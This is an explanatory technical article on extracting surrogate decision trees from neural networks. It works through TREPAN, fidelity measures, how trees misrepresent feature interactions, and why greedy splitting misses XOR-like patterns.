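# Decision trees as explanations of deep learning models: feature interactions, noise and fidelity

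## How a decision tree is extracted from a neural network

A decision tree sorts each input through a series of simple tests and makes the same prediction for every input that ends up in the same place. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, joined by weights that are adjusted during training. Networks often predict better than trees, but a reader who inspects the weights can seldom tell which features of the input (recorded properties, such as a patient's age) matter or how they combine. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to get around this by training a small decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to reproduce a network's outputs, and then reading the tree.

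The hope behind the method has hardly changed. According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), people can interpret a surrogate in place of a black-box model, which they can run but not read, if the two are similar enough. How far this holds depends a good deal on how the tree is extracted.

### Reading a tree

The *Decision Trees* section of the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, includes a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three classes. Its top node, the root, tests whether a flower's petals are at most 0.80 cm wide. Flowers that pass go to class 0. The others go to a second node, which puts those with petals at most 1.75 cm wide in class 1 and the rest in class 2.

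The tree has two internal nodes, where it tests a feature, and three leaves, where it gives an answer. Its depth, the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf, is two. Each path is a rule, such as "if the petal width is above 0.80 cm and at most 1.75 cm, then class 1". Every possible flower reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules cover all cases without overlapping. A tree's size grows quickly with depth. A full tree of depth four has 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves.

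### Growing a tree one split at a time

Suppose a network screens loan applications, and ten applications have gone through it.

| Application | Income (thousands) | Late payments | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | refuse |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | refuse |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | refuse |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | approve |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | refuse |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | approve |
| 7 | 42 | 0 | approve |
| 8 | 47 | 5 | refuse |
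| 9 | 55 | 2 | approve |
| 10 | 60 | 1 | approve |

Training a tree involves choosing splits that make the groups less mixed. How mixed a group is is usually called its impurity, and one common measure of impurity is the Gini index. If p_k is the share of class k in a node, the index is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over all classes. A node with five approvals and five refusals has an index of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the highest value possible with two classes. A node with only one class has an index of 0.

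The procedure tries every threshold between two neighbouring values of a feature, which gives nine for income and five for late payments. For each threshold, it computes the Gini index of the two resulting groups and averages them, weighting each group by its size. An income threshold of 26.5 puts three applications on the low side, all refusals (Gini 0), and seven on the high side, five approvals and two refusals (Gini 0.408). The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.408 = 0.286, and no other income threshold gives a lower one. A threshold of 2.5 late payments puts four refusals on the low-Gini side (Gini 0) and five approvals with one refusal on the other (Gini 0.278). The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167, the lowest of the fourteen, so the root splits on late payments.

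The procedure then repeats within each group. The four refusals need no further split. Among the other six applications, an income threshold of 23,000 separates the one refusal from the five approvals, which completes the tree. The tree predicts approval for applicants with at most two late payments and an income above 23,000, and refusal for all others.

When the output is a number, such as the network's probability of approval, variance usually replaces the Gini index. Variance is the average squared distance of a node's outputs from their mean. For two classes coded as 0 and 1, it is p(1 − p), half the Gini index, so the two measures pick the same splits.

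Greedy splitting builds the tree by giving each node the split that lowers impurity most at that step, and it never revises earlier splits. Constructing the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) points out, so practical algorithms are mostly heuristics like this one, although exact methods have improved in recent years. Greedy splitting does not detect features that lower impurity only in combination.

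### What makes a tree a surrogate

In the loan example, the tree is a surrogate because the last column records the network's predictions. If that column recorded which borrowers repaid, the same arithmetic would produce an ordinary decision tree, an alternative to the network that explains nothing about it. The two kinds of tree need almost the same code. A listing in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network on the original class labels, runs it on the same inputs, and fits a tree of depth 3 to the labels the network predicts.

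Because the tree is trained to match the network's outputs rather than the true outcomes, an error is any disagreement with the network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a classifier for the nodes of a graph, treats any such disagreement as a defect of the rules, not the model. A surrogate should therefore reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. Fidelity measures how well it does this, in its simplest form as the percentage of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Accuracy measures agreement with the true outcomes, so a faithful copy of an inaccurate network has high fidelity and low accuracy.

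Some researchers build the network itself in the shape of a tree, so the tree that explains the predictions also makes them. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) instead presents an algorithm, RENTT, that turns a trained network into a tree with identical outputs, whereas a surrogate tree gives up exactness to stay small. Nodes in the RENTT tree can test several features together, and the paper uses summaries of feature importance to make the result readable.

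### TREPAN

Much of the later work builds on TREPAN, an algorithm from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). In ordinary tree training, every split divides the examples, so splits lower in the tree are based on fewer and fewer of them. TREPAN generates extra inputs wherever the tree needs them and labels them with the trained network, which serves as an oracle because it can return a class for any input.

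TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples and replaces their true classes with the network's predictions. It then generates artificial inputs by drawing each feature separately from a distribution estimated from the training data. It estimates these distributions with frequency counts for discrete features and kernel density estimates, which are smooth curves fitted to the observed values, for continuous ones. An artificial patient's age and cholesterol level are therefore drawn independently, ignoring any correlation between them. Further down the tree, artificial inputs must also satisfy every test on the path from the root. The training examples and artificial inputs together form the query sample, and in the 1995 experiments TREPAN used at least 1,000 of them to choose each split.

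Drawing each feature separately can lower fidelity, because real features depend on one another. Craven (1996) found this in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of the algorithm. On a task of diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity was 89.3% with the artificial inputs and over 95% without them. Leaving them out made the trees clearly worse on three of the other five tasks.

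Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they turn to the next. TREPAN grows its trees best-first, which means that it always expands the node with the most fidelity to gain. It scores a node n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network already agree. Take a node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement. Its score is 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and goes first. The product is simply the share of all inputs on which the tree departs from the network at that node. A region that few inputs reach can therefore be badly wrong and still wait a long time for its split, or never get one before the tree hits its size limit.

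TREPAN's splits are more complex than those in the loan example. TREPAN finds the best single test and then tries adding conditions to it to form what Craven and Shavlik call an m-of-n split, which succeeds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is equivalent to the longer formula (a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c). This keeps the number of nodes down, but a tree with few nodes is not always easy to read. One tree in Craven's thesis, for recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, has two internal nodes. One tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the other whether at least 14 of 28 do. The 11-of-13 test alone can be satisfied by 92 combinations of true and false.

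TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it is very likely that the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same class. It queries the network until the probability that the most common class makes up less than 1 − ε of the node falls below δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, which by the formula in the thesis requires 52 inputs in a row with the same class. Such a leaf can still contain a region, up to about 5% of the node, where the network's output is different. TREPAN also stops growing the tree when it reaches a size set by the user, which was 15 internal nodes in these experiments.

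Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the true labels. All the percentages come from test examples not used in training.

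| Task | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

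The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters task. So a tree learned from a network can predict better than one learned from the data alone, at least where the network is the better predictor.

The promoter figures also show that similar accuracy does not guarantee close fidelity. The tree was only three points less accurate than the network, yet it disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test sequences. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of the sequences. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree failed to reproduce more than half of the network's errors, which are what an auditor would most want to see.

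These networks were small, with at most one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) of no more than 40 units. Craven later extracted trees with up to 31 internal nodes on six tasks, one of which used ensembles of twenty networks, and fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. None of these results are evidence about networks with many layers.

Most of TREPAN's successors still use the network as an oracle but change other parts of the method. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists versions that first remove unimportant inputs from the network, or that keep TREPAN's sampling but grow the tree with the standard CART algorithm. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses learning theory to estimate how much training data and how many nodes the tree needs, and applies the method to BERT-based language models.

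### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, returned to single-feature splits and focused on sampling. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which represents the data as bell-shaped clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. Features vary independently within a cloud, but because the clouds have different centres, the mixture can capture some of the correlation between features. At each node, the algorithm draws new points from the mixture that satisfy the tests on the path to that node, runs the model being explained on them, and chooses the split that lowers Gini impurity most.

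They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would build with unlimited data as the batches grow. This removes sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee that the greedy tree is close to the network.

In their tests, the method had higher fidelity than CART on every problem, though sometimes only slightly. They measured fidelity for classifiers by F1, which balances false alarms against misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, the method scored 0.956 and CART 0.949. For one trained on skin diseases, the scores were 0.997 for the method and 0.964 for CART.

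Bastani and colleagues tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could read such a tree. The students answered questions about a model of diabetes risk, using either a tree with 31 nodes or a rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else statements. They did better overall with the tree (p = 0.02). On one question, about which parts of the explanation applied to a given group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. On a second problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the tree's advantage over a set of rules was not statistically significant.

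Nobody in the study read a tree extracted from a neural network. The diabetes model was a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, and the cart's controller came from a direct calculation of the best policy. The questions were also about the tree, so a student could get full marks even if the tree misdescribed the forest. Bastani and colleagues separately compared the tree's answers with the forest's on four of the five diabetes questions, and they matched on all four.

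### The case for surrogate trees

Craven preferred trees to loose sets of rules because a tree covers every possible input, whereas a set of rules can leave some out. A tree also grows one node at a time, so the user can stop when the balance between size and fidelity seems right. Bastani and colleagues add that a tree assumes no particular formula, so it can follow a complicated model closely, yet has enough structure for people to read. It also describes the whole model at once, so nobody has to check predictions one by one, as they would with explanations of single predictions.

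The patterns people have found by reading the trees are more persuasive than these general points. The diabetes tree predicted low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical connection, but suggested that patients with any such diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year and may have had advice that lowered their risk. The pattern was present in both the forest and the data. Importance scores for single features did not reveal it because it holds only within that group of patients.

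*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter workshop paper by the same researchers, examines neural networks that identify the origin of wines. The feature "chlorides" appeared near the top of the trees extracted from the networks that performed poorly, but in none of the trees from those that performed well. This gave the researchers a starting point for investigating the poor performance.

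Recent advocates make much the same claims. *UNAD+* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, fits a surrogate tree to its random forest to display "dominant rules, feature interactions, and broad decision boundaries", and recommends the tree for auditing, validation and debugging. Vidal and Ferry (2026) are warier in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They distinguish models that are readable by design from explanations added afterwards, including surrogates, and caution that such explanations can mislead, vary or be manipulated.

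Bastani and colleagues, who advocate extracting trees, write that a tree mirrors the model's computation "as long as the approximation quality is good". The approximation can be poor because a small tree cannot represent how the network combines its features, however good the training, or because a suitable small tree exists but greedy splitting does not find it. Even a high fidelity score may not show that the tree mirrors the computation, since trees with quite different splits can agree with the same network on nearly every test input.

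## What a small tree can express about interacting features

Decision trees can represent interactions between features, and some interactions take only a few leaves. But a network can combine features in ways that would take a tree hundreds or thousands of leaves to reproduce. A tree too small to reproduce these combinations omits detail, and it can also show an interaction that the network does not have.

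### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact when the effect of one on the output changes with the value of the other. Suppose a model f has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Switching x1 on changes the output by f(1,1) − f(0,1) if x2 is on, and by f(1,0) − f(0,0) if x2 is off. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives the mixed difference:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

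If the mixed difference is 0, x1 has the same effect whatever the value of x2, and the model is additive, meaning its output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature. Two features with many values do not interact if the mixed difference is 0 for every choice of two values of each, with all other features held fixed.

Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Letter to the Editor*, also define an interaction as a departure from an additive model. In their medical example, a good ultrasound device helps a hospital assess the health of a fetus only if the staff know how to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that untrained staff are right 10% of the time with or without the device, and trained staff are right 40% of the time without it and 90% with it. The device adds 50 percentage points for trained staff and nothing for untrained staff, so the mixed difference is 0.9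 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Two features can be correlated without interacting. In the same example, hospitals with trained staff also tend to have clean floors, so the two features are correlated, but they do not interact because the benefit of training does not depend on the floors.

*Data science and automation in the process of theorizing* notes that machine-learning writers often use "interaction" for a wider class of associations between variables. The narrow definition has a practical advantage because anyone who can run a network can compute a mixed difference from four runs.

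Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. Many classification networks first compute the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class, and then convert them to a probability. For example, the log-odds −3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 are additive in x1 and x2.

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds | Probability | Class, with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 0 |
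| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

The same network has no interaction in its log-odds, a moderate one in its probabilities and a strong one in its hard labels. A surrogate tree trained on the hard labels will show that class 1 requires both features, which is true of the labels. A reader who concludes that the network treats the two features as a special combination will be wrong, because the network only adds them up and compares the total with a threshold.

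### Why trees can represent any interaction

Every path in a tree is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, so a tree can express some interactions with very few leaves. If the output is 1 only when all of k features are on, a tree can test them one after another and stop at the first that is off, which takes k + 1 leaves. XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is on, takes four leaves. *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* includes a diagram of such a pattern, in which no single split helps but splitting on both variables separates the classes perfectly.

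A tree with 2^k leaves can represent any function of k on/off features, because it can give every possible input its own leaf. With continuous features, a tree can approximate any continuous function as closely as required by cutting the input space into small enough boxes.

Trees are much worse at representing sums. Each leaf gives a single output, so a tree needs at least as many leaves as the function has different values. The sum x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x3 + … + 512·x10 has ten coefficients and no interactions. It takes 1,024 different values when each feature is 0 or 1, so an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves.

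### Parity and slanted boundaries

Parity is the hardest case for a tree with single-feature splits. The parity of k features is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise, so flipping any one feature flips the output. If a path skips a feature, its leaf gives the same output whether that feature is on or off, so it is wrong for half the inputs that reach it. A correct tree must therefore test all k features on every path, which takes 2^k leaves, one for each input.

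If all inputs are equally likely, a tree of depth less than k agrees with the parity of k binary features on exactly half of them, the same as guessing. Letting some paths run to full depth hardly helps. With ten features there are 1,024 inputs, and a leaf that isolates one of them gets that input right, where guessing would be right half the time. Each such leaf therefore gains half an input, so a tree with 100 leaves can agree with parity on at most 54.9% of inputs.

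A network needs only ten hidden units for the same task. Unit j switches on when at least j features are on, and the output adds the units with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1 and so on. With three features on, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two it is 1 − 1 = 0. A function that a small network can compute can therefore require a very large tree. Exact parity over many features is probably rare in practice, so it is better seen as a worst case than a typical one.

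Slanted boundaries are a more common problem. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and a network predicts class 1 when x1 + x2 exceeds 1. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

Divide the square into m columns of equal width. The diagonal drops by 1/m across each column, and the best horizontal cut is halfway down that drop. This leaves two small triangles on the wrong side of the cut. Their short sides are 1/(2m) long, so each triangle has an area of 1/(8m²). With two triangles in each of m columns, the total error is

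m × 2 × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m).

This construction needs 25 columns with two leaves each, or 50 leaves, to agree with the network on 99% of the square, and 500 leaves to agree on 99.9%. The 50-leaf tree has a different threshold for x2 in each of 25 ranges of x1, which looks like an intricate interaction, even though the network's score is the sum of two numbers.

### When the tree shows an interaction that does not exist

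Limiting a tree's size can make it show an interaction that the network doesn't have, even when the query sample has no noise and covers every possible input. Suppose a network computes 2·x1 + x2, where both features are 0 or 1 and all four inputs are equally likely. The outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the mixed difference is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the features don't interact in the network.

Now allow the tree three leaves. Splitting on x1 lowers the variance from 1.25 to 0.25, while splitting on x2 lowers it only to 1, so the root tests x1. One more split is allowed, and the tree can use it on x2 in only one of the two branches. If it picks the branch where x1 is on, the result is this:

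| x1 | x2 | Network's output | Tree's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed difference | | 0 | 1 |

In the tree, x2 matters only when x1 is on, but in the network x2 adds 1 whether x1 is on or off. The tree therefore shows an interaction that the network doesn't have, and this false interaction is as large as the whole effect of x2.

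Better training would not fix this, because no three-leaf tree approximates the network more closely, but a fourth leaf would remove the error. The error is also hard to see from the fidelity score, because the tree accounts for 90% of the variance in the network's output (R² = 0.90). Splitting the other branch instead would give the same R² but suggest the opposite, that x2 matters only when x1 is off.

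Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, advises that features directly above or below one another in a surrogate tree may interact in the model. In the example, x2 is directly below x1, so a reader following this advice would suspect an interaction that does not exist. The same would happen with four leaves, when the tree copies the network perfectly, because x2 is then below x1 in both branches. Any tree that tests more than one feature must have one feature directly below another somewhere, so a reader would find at least one possible interaction in every such tree, including trees extracted from purely additive models.

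Hall supports the advice with simulated data that had four relevant features, renamed a, b, c and d here, and eight irrelevant ones. The true label was 1 when a·b + |c|·d², plus some noise, was at least 0.42. Hall trained a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up many small trees, and extracted a surrogate tree from it. All four relevant features appeared prominently in the surrogate tree. Hall read the tree as confirming an interaction between c and d and showing further ones between d, b and a.

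The formula multiplies c and d in some form, but b and d are in separate terms, so they do not interact in the score. They interact only in the label, because the cut-off at 0.42 makes the effect of each term depend on the size of the other. For the same reason, every pair of the four relevant features interacts in the label. The simulation therefore had no pair of influential but additive features for which the advice could have wrongly suggested an interaction.

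Boulesteix and colleagues describe a stricter way to read a tree. If x1 and x2 have only separate effects, the tree should ideally split on x2 in both branches below x1, with the same effect in each. A tree suggests a possible interaction if the two branches split on different features, if only one branch splits, or if both have the same split but with different effects. By this standard, the four-leaf tree for 2·x1 + x2 correctly shows no interaction, but the three-leaf tree still suggests one because only one of its branches splits again.

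They warn that the ideal pattern is extremely rare in finite samples because random variation nearly always makes the branches differ, so "in practice a tree almost always looks as if there were interactions". Their letter is about random forests trained on ordinary data. Someone extracting a surrogate tree can reduce this variation by running the network on more inputs, but that would not help the three-leaf tree, which already has perfect data.

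Using many trees does not solve the problem either. *Diversity Forests* reports that methods for finding interactions in ordinary tree ensembles are typically poor at distinguishing pairs of features that interact from pairs in which each feature only has a strong effect of its own.

Hall's own precautions are more useful than the rule about neighbouring features. Hall warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model, and recommends checking the tree against individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. An ICE plot shows how the model's output changes as one feature of a single input varies. A partial dependence plot shows the average of such curves. Individual curves that depart from the average often indicate an interaction.

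For 2·x1 + x2, the curve for x2 rises from 0 to 1 when x1 is off and from 2 to 3 when x1 is on. The curves are parallel, so x1 and x2 do not interact. The check works because it uses the model's outputs instead of the tree's. A pair of neighbouring features in a surrogate tree is best treated as a possible interaction to test in this way.

### Trees with a single split

The smallest possible tree is a stump, which has one split and two leaves. A single stump uses only one feature, so it cannot show an interaction. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that uses a collection of stumps as the surrogate. AdaBoost trains the stumps one after another, concentrating on the cases that earlier stumps got wrong, and then combines their predictions by weighted vote.

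The total of the votes is additive by construction, because each stump contributes an amount that depends on one feature. This reverses the strengths and weaknesses of an ordinary tree. A weighted sum of two stumps can reproduce 2·x1 + x2 exactly, without a false interaction. But no number of stumps can reproduce XOR. In any additive score s,

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1).

A stump is a tree with a single split, so a vote of stumps adds up a separate contribution from each feature. For two binary features, the total scores must therefore satisfy s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0). XOR requires both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, so a vote of stumps cannot represent it. Stumps can still produce some interactions in the hard labels, such as a class that requires both features, because the label depends on whether the total score passes a cut-off.

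Chatzimparmpas and colleagues acknowledge that their method might ignore interactions, which would make the surrogate less accurate where interactions are critical. On breast-cancer data with nine features, three stumps still agreed with the original model on over 97% of the training cases, and eleven stumps agreed on all of them. On diabetes data, eight stumps reached over 90%, and the best of 50 surrogates, with many more stumps, reached about 96%.

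In both cases the original model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which is mostly a sum of single-feature functions, with some terms for pairs of features. A set of stumps is well suited to copying such a model, so the results are weak evidence of how well stumps would copy a deep network that relies on interactions.

### Larger trees, richer leaves and richer splits

Adding leaves is the simplest remedy, and it works for small problems such as the three-leaf tree. For the slanted boundary, however, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many leaves. Readers may also miss some of what a larger tree expresses. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite an evaluation of a similar tool, based on rules, in which participants almost always examined at most two conditions at a time. Some paths in a tree with 50 leaves have at least six conditions.

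A tree can also have a small formula in each leaf instead of a constant. In the master's thesis *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, Loibl (2023) fits additive models in the leaves, aiming to reserve the splits for interactions. A single leaf can then hold 2·x1 + x2, so the tree needs no splits to represent that function. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compare the same four algorithms for building such trees in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*.

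Loibl found that two of the four algorithms did particularly well when features had different effects in distinct subgroups. When an interaction changed smoothly, all four needed many regions to perform well, and the trees became hard to interpret.

A small tree can only approximate an interaction such as the product x1·x2. The effect of x2 is equal to x1, so it changes continuously, and no split can create regions where it is constant. If the features are spread evenly over the unit square, cutting the square into m strips along x1 and fitting an additive formula in each leaves 1/m² of the interaction's variance unexplained. Ten strips leave only 1%, but the reader then has ten formulas to compare.

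Loibl also found that, in simulations with two equally strong interactions, some algorithms split more often on features with many possible thresholds. So even in these trees, the first split does not reliably indicate the strongest interaction.

Richer splits can save far more leaves. For example, TREPAN's m-of-n splits test whether at least m of n conditions hold. If the conditions can hold or fail independently, an ordinary tree needs C(n+1, m) leaves to copy one such test, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. By this formula, the 11-of-13 test in Craven's thesis replaces 364 leaves, and the 14-of-28 test replaces about 78 million. A tree can also compute the parity of 10 conditions with 11 leaves instead of 1,024, using tests for "at least 1 of 10", "at least 2 of 10" and so on to separate the possible counts.

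An oblique split tests a weighted sum of features, so a tree can represent the slanted boundary x1 + x2 > 1 with one split and two leaves. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg) describes OC1, an algorithm that searches for oblique splits, and compares it with C4.5, which splits on single features. The trees were trained on true labels, so the results measure accuracy rather than fidelity to a network.

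| Task | OC1 accuracy | OC1 leaves | C4.5 accuracy | C4.5 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stars and galaxies | 95.0% | 13.0 | 93.3% | 77.9 |
| Breast cancer | 96.2% | 2.8 | 95.3% | 9.8 |
| Diabetes | 74.4% | 5.4 | 71.4% | 56.3 |
| Irises | 94.7% | 3.1 | 95.1% | 4.6 |

A tree with fewer leaves is not always simpler. Murthy and colleagues point out that an oblique tree can contain more information than a larger ordinary tree because its tests are more complex. The star and galaxy data have 14 features, so each oblique test can involve 14 weights and a threshold. An oblique tree with 13 leaves has 12 tests, which can contain up to 180 numbers. An ordinary tree with 78 leaves has 77 tests, each with one feature and one threshold, for a total of 154 items. A test on a weighted sum of 14 features is also much like a unit in a neural network, and the tree was supposed to spare readers from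 having to interpret those units.

Good oblique splits are also hard to find. With n training examples and d features, there are at most n·d ordinary splits but up to 2^d × C(n, d) oblique ones. For 1,000 examples and ten features, these limits are 10,000 and roughly 3 × 10^26. Finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it efficiently.

Murthy and colleagues tested OC1 on artificial data with ten features and two classes that a single oblique split separates perfectly, so the ideal tree has two leaves. OC1's trees averaged 67 leaves without random restarts and jumps, and 13.9 with 20 of each. Another method, designed around linear separators, averaged 2.2 leaves.

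### Fitting the tree near one input

To explain a single prediction, local methods fit a simple surrogate model to the network's behaviour only near that input. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a surrogate, usually a linear formula, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

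Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, meaning the size of the region it describes. In a toy example, a tree of depth five with seven leaves agreed with the model over the whole input space 92% of the time. They argue that in a suitable smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a simpler tree could match it.

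Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on data arranged in circles and fitted trees to points drawn from smaller and smaller regions around one input. With no limit on size, the trees had good fidelity and became simpler as the region shrank. They repeated the experiment with the depth limited to four and to one.

A surrogate fitted to a smaller region covers fewer inputs, and one for a very small region would probably be of little use, even if it were accurate and easy to read. The explanation can also change with the region. In logistic regressions fitted to a network trained on two interlocking crescents, one feature's coefficient was positive in the widest region and negative in the narrower ones.

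Shrinking the region helps a tree when it excludes bends in the boundary or other complications further away, but not when the boundary is straight and slanted. In a square of any size with the boundary as its diagonal, a staircase of m columns gets 1/(4m) of the area wrong. The error disappears only if the region misses the boundary, in which case the tree needs just a single leaf, which explains nothing.

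A similar limit applies to numerical outputs. Suppose the network is locally a sum of d equally weighted features, and the altered inputs are spread evenly over a cube. The best R² that a tree with L leaves can reach is at most

1 − L^(−2/d).

The limit does not depend on the size of the cube. With 16 leaves, it is 0.94 for two features but only 0.43 for ten, because there are too few splits to divide every feature finely. A linear surrogate would score 1. Any smooth function becomes closer to linear as the cube shrinks, so using a smaller cube favours the linear surrogate over the tree.

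Whether trees improve on linear surrogates depends on the model being explained. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced LIME's linear formula with trees of depth two to ten. When these trees explained random forests on eight datasets, R² was higher than with standard LIME in every comparison, by 0.32 on average. However, random forests are themselves made of axis-aligned splits, so trees are well suited to approximating them. A tree of depth ten can also have up to 1,024 leaves.

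Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran a test closer to explaining deep learning. They used a linear surrogate, an ordinary greedy tree and a neural decision tree to explain networks with four hidden layers on eight datasets, and measured fidelity by R² on the altered inputs.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
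| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree did better than the linear surrogate on six of the eight datasets. It did much worse on Diabetes and Ames housing, the two on which the linear surrogate fitted well, as one would expect if the networks were close to linear near the inputs being explained. On five of the six datasets where the ordinary tree did better, it still left between 22% and 61% of the local variance unexplained.

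Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the number of hidden layers. The ordinary tree's local fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three hidden layers. They attribute this to the tree's rigid, axis-aligned splits, which cannot fit the smooth, curved functions that deeper networks compute. The linear surrogate's fidelity declined faster, with R² often below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because all the networks in the main comparison had four hidden layers and the linear surrogate's R² still ranged from 0.243 to 0.886.

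The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames housing. The method builds it by rewriting an ordinary tree as a small network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It then replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth function, tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ controls the sharpness. Finally, it adjusts all the splits and leaf values together to match the original network.

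This flexibility makes the result less like an ordinary tree, which sends an input just above a threshold entirely to one side. In the experiments, γ is 1, so an input 0.1 above a threshold gets a value of about 0.1 where a hard test would give 1. Many leaves then contribute to the output, and no single path accounts for it. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that people can still trace a path from root to leaf and read off the rules. However, they measure stability and smoothness by comparing explanations that give one importance score per feature, and such scores cannot show how the features interact.

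## Why greedy splitting overlooks interactions

Greedy splitting may never find a small tree that represents an interaction exactly, even when one exists, because it scores each split only by its immediate gain.

### XOR, where no first split helps

Suppose a network computes the XOR of x1 and x2, and every feature is on half the time, independently of the others. Whether x1 is on or off, the output is 1 for half the inputs, so the Gini index is 0.5 before a split on x1 and 0.5 in both groups after it, and x1 has zero correlation with the output. The same is true of x2, and of any feature that the network ignores. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*, note that changing the impurity measure makes no difference, because every feature has zero gain under all the standard ones.

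Yet a tree of depth two can represent the function exactly, because once the root splits on x1, a split on x2 lowers the Gini index from 0.5 to 0 in both branches. If x1 and x2 are the only features, greedy splitting finds this tree whichever feature it splits on first, unless a stopping rule halts it at the root because no split lowers impurity. With 99 irrelevant features added, the first split depends on random variation in the query sample and has a 2 in 101 chance of falling on x1 or x2.

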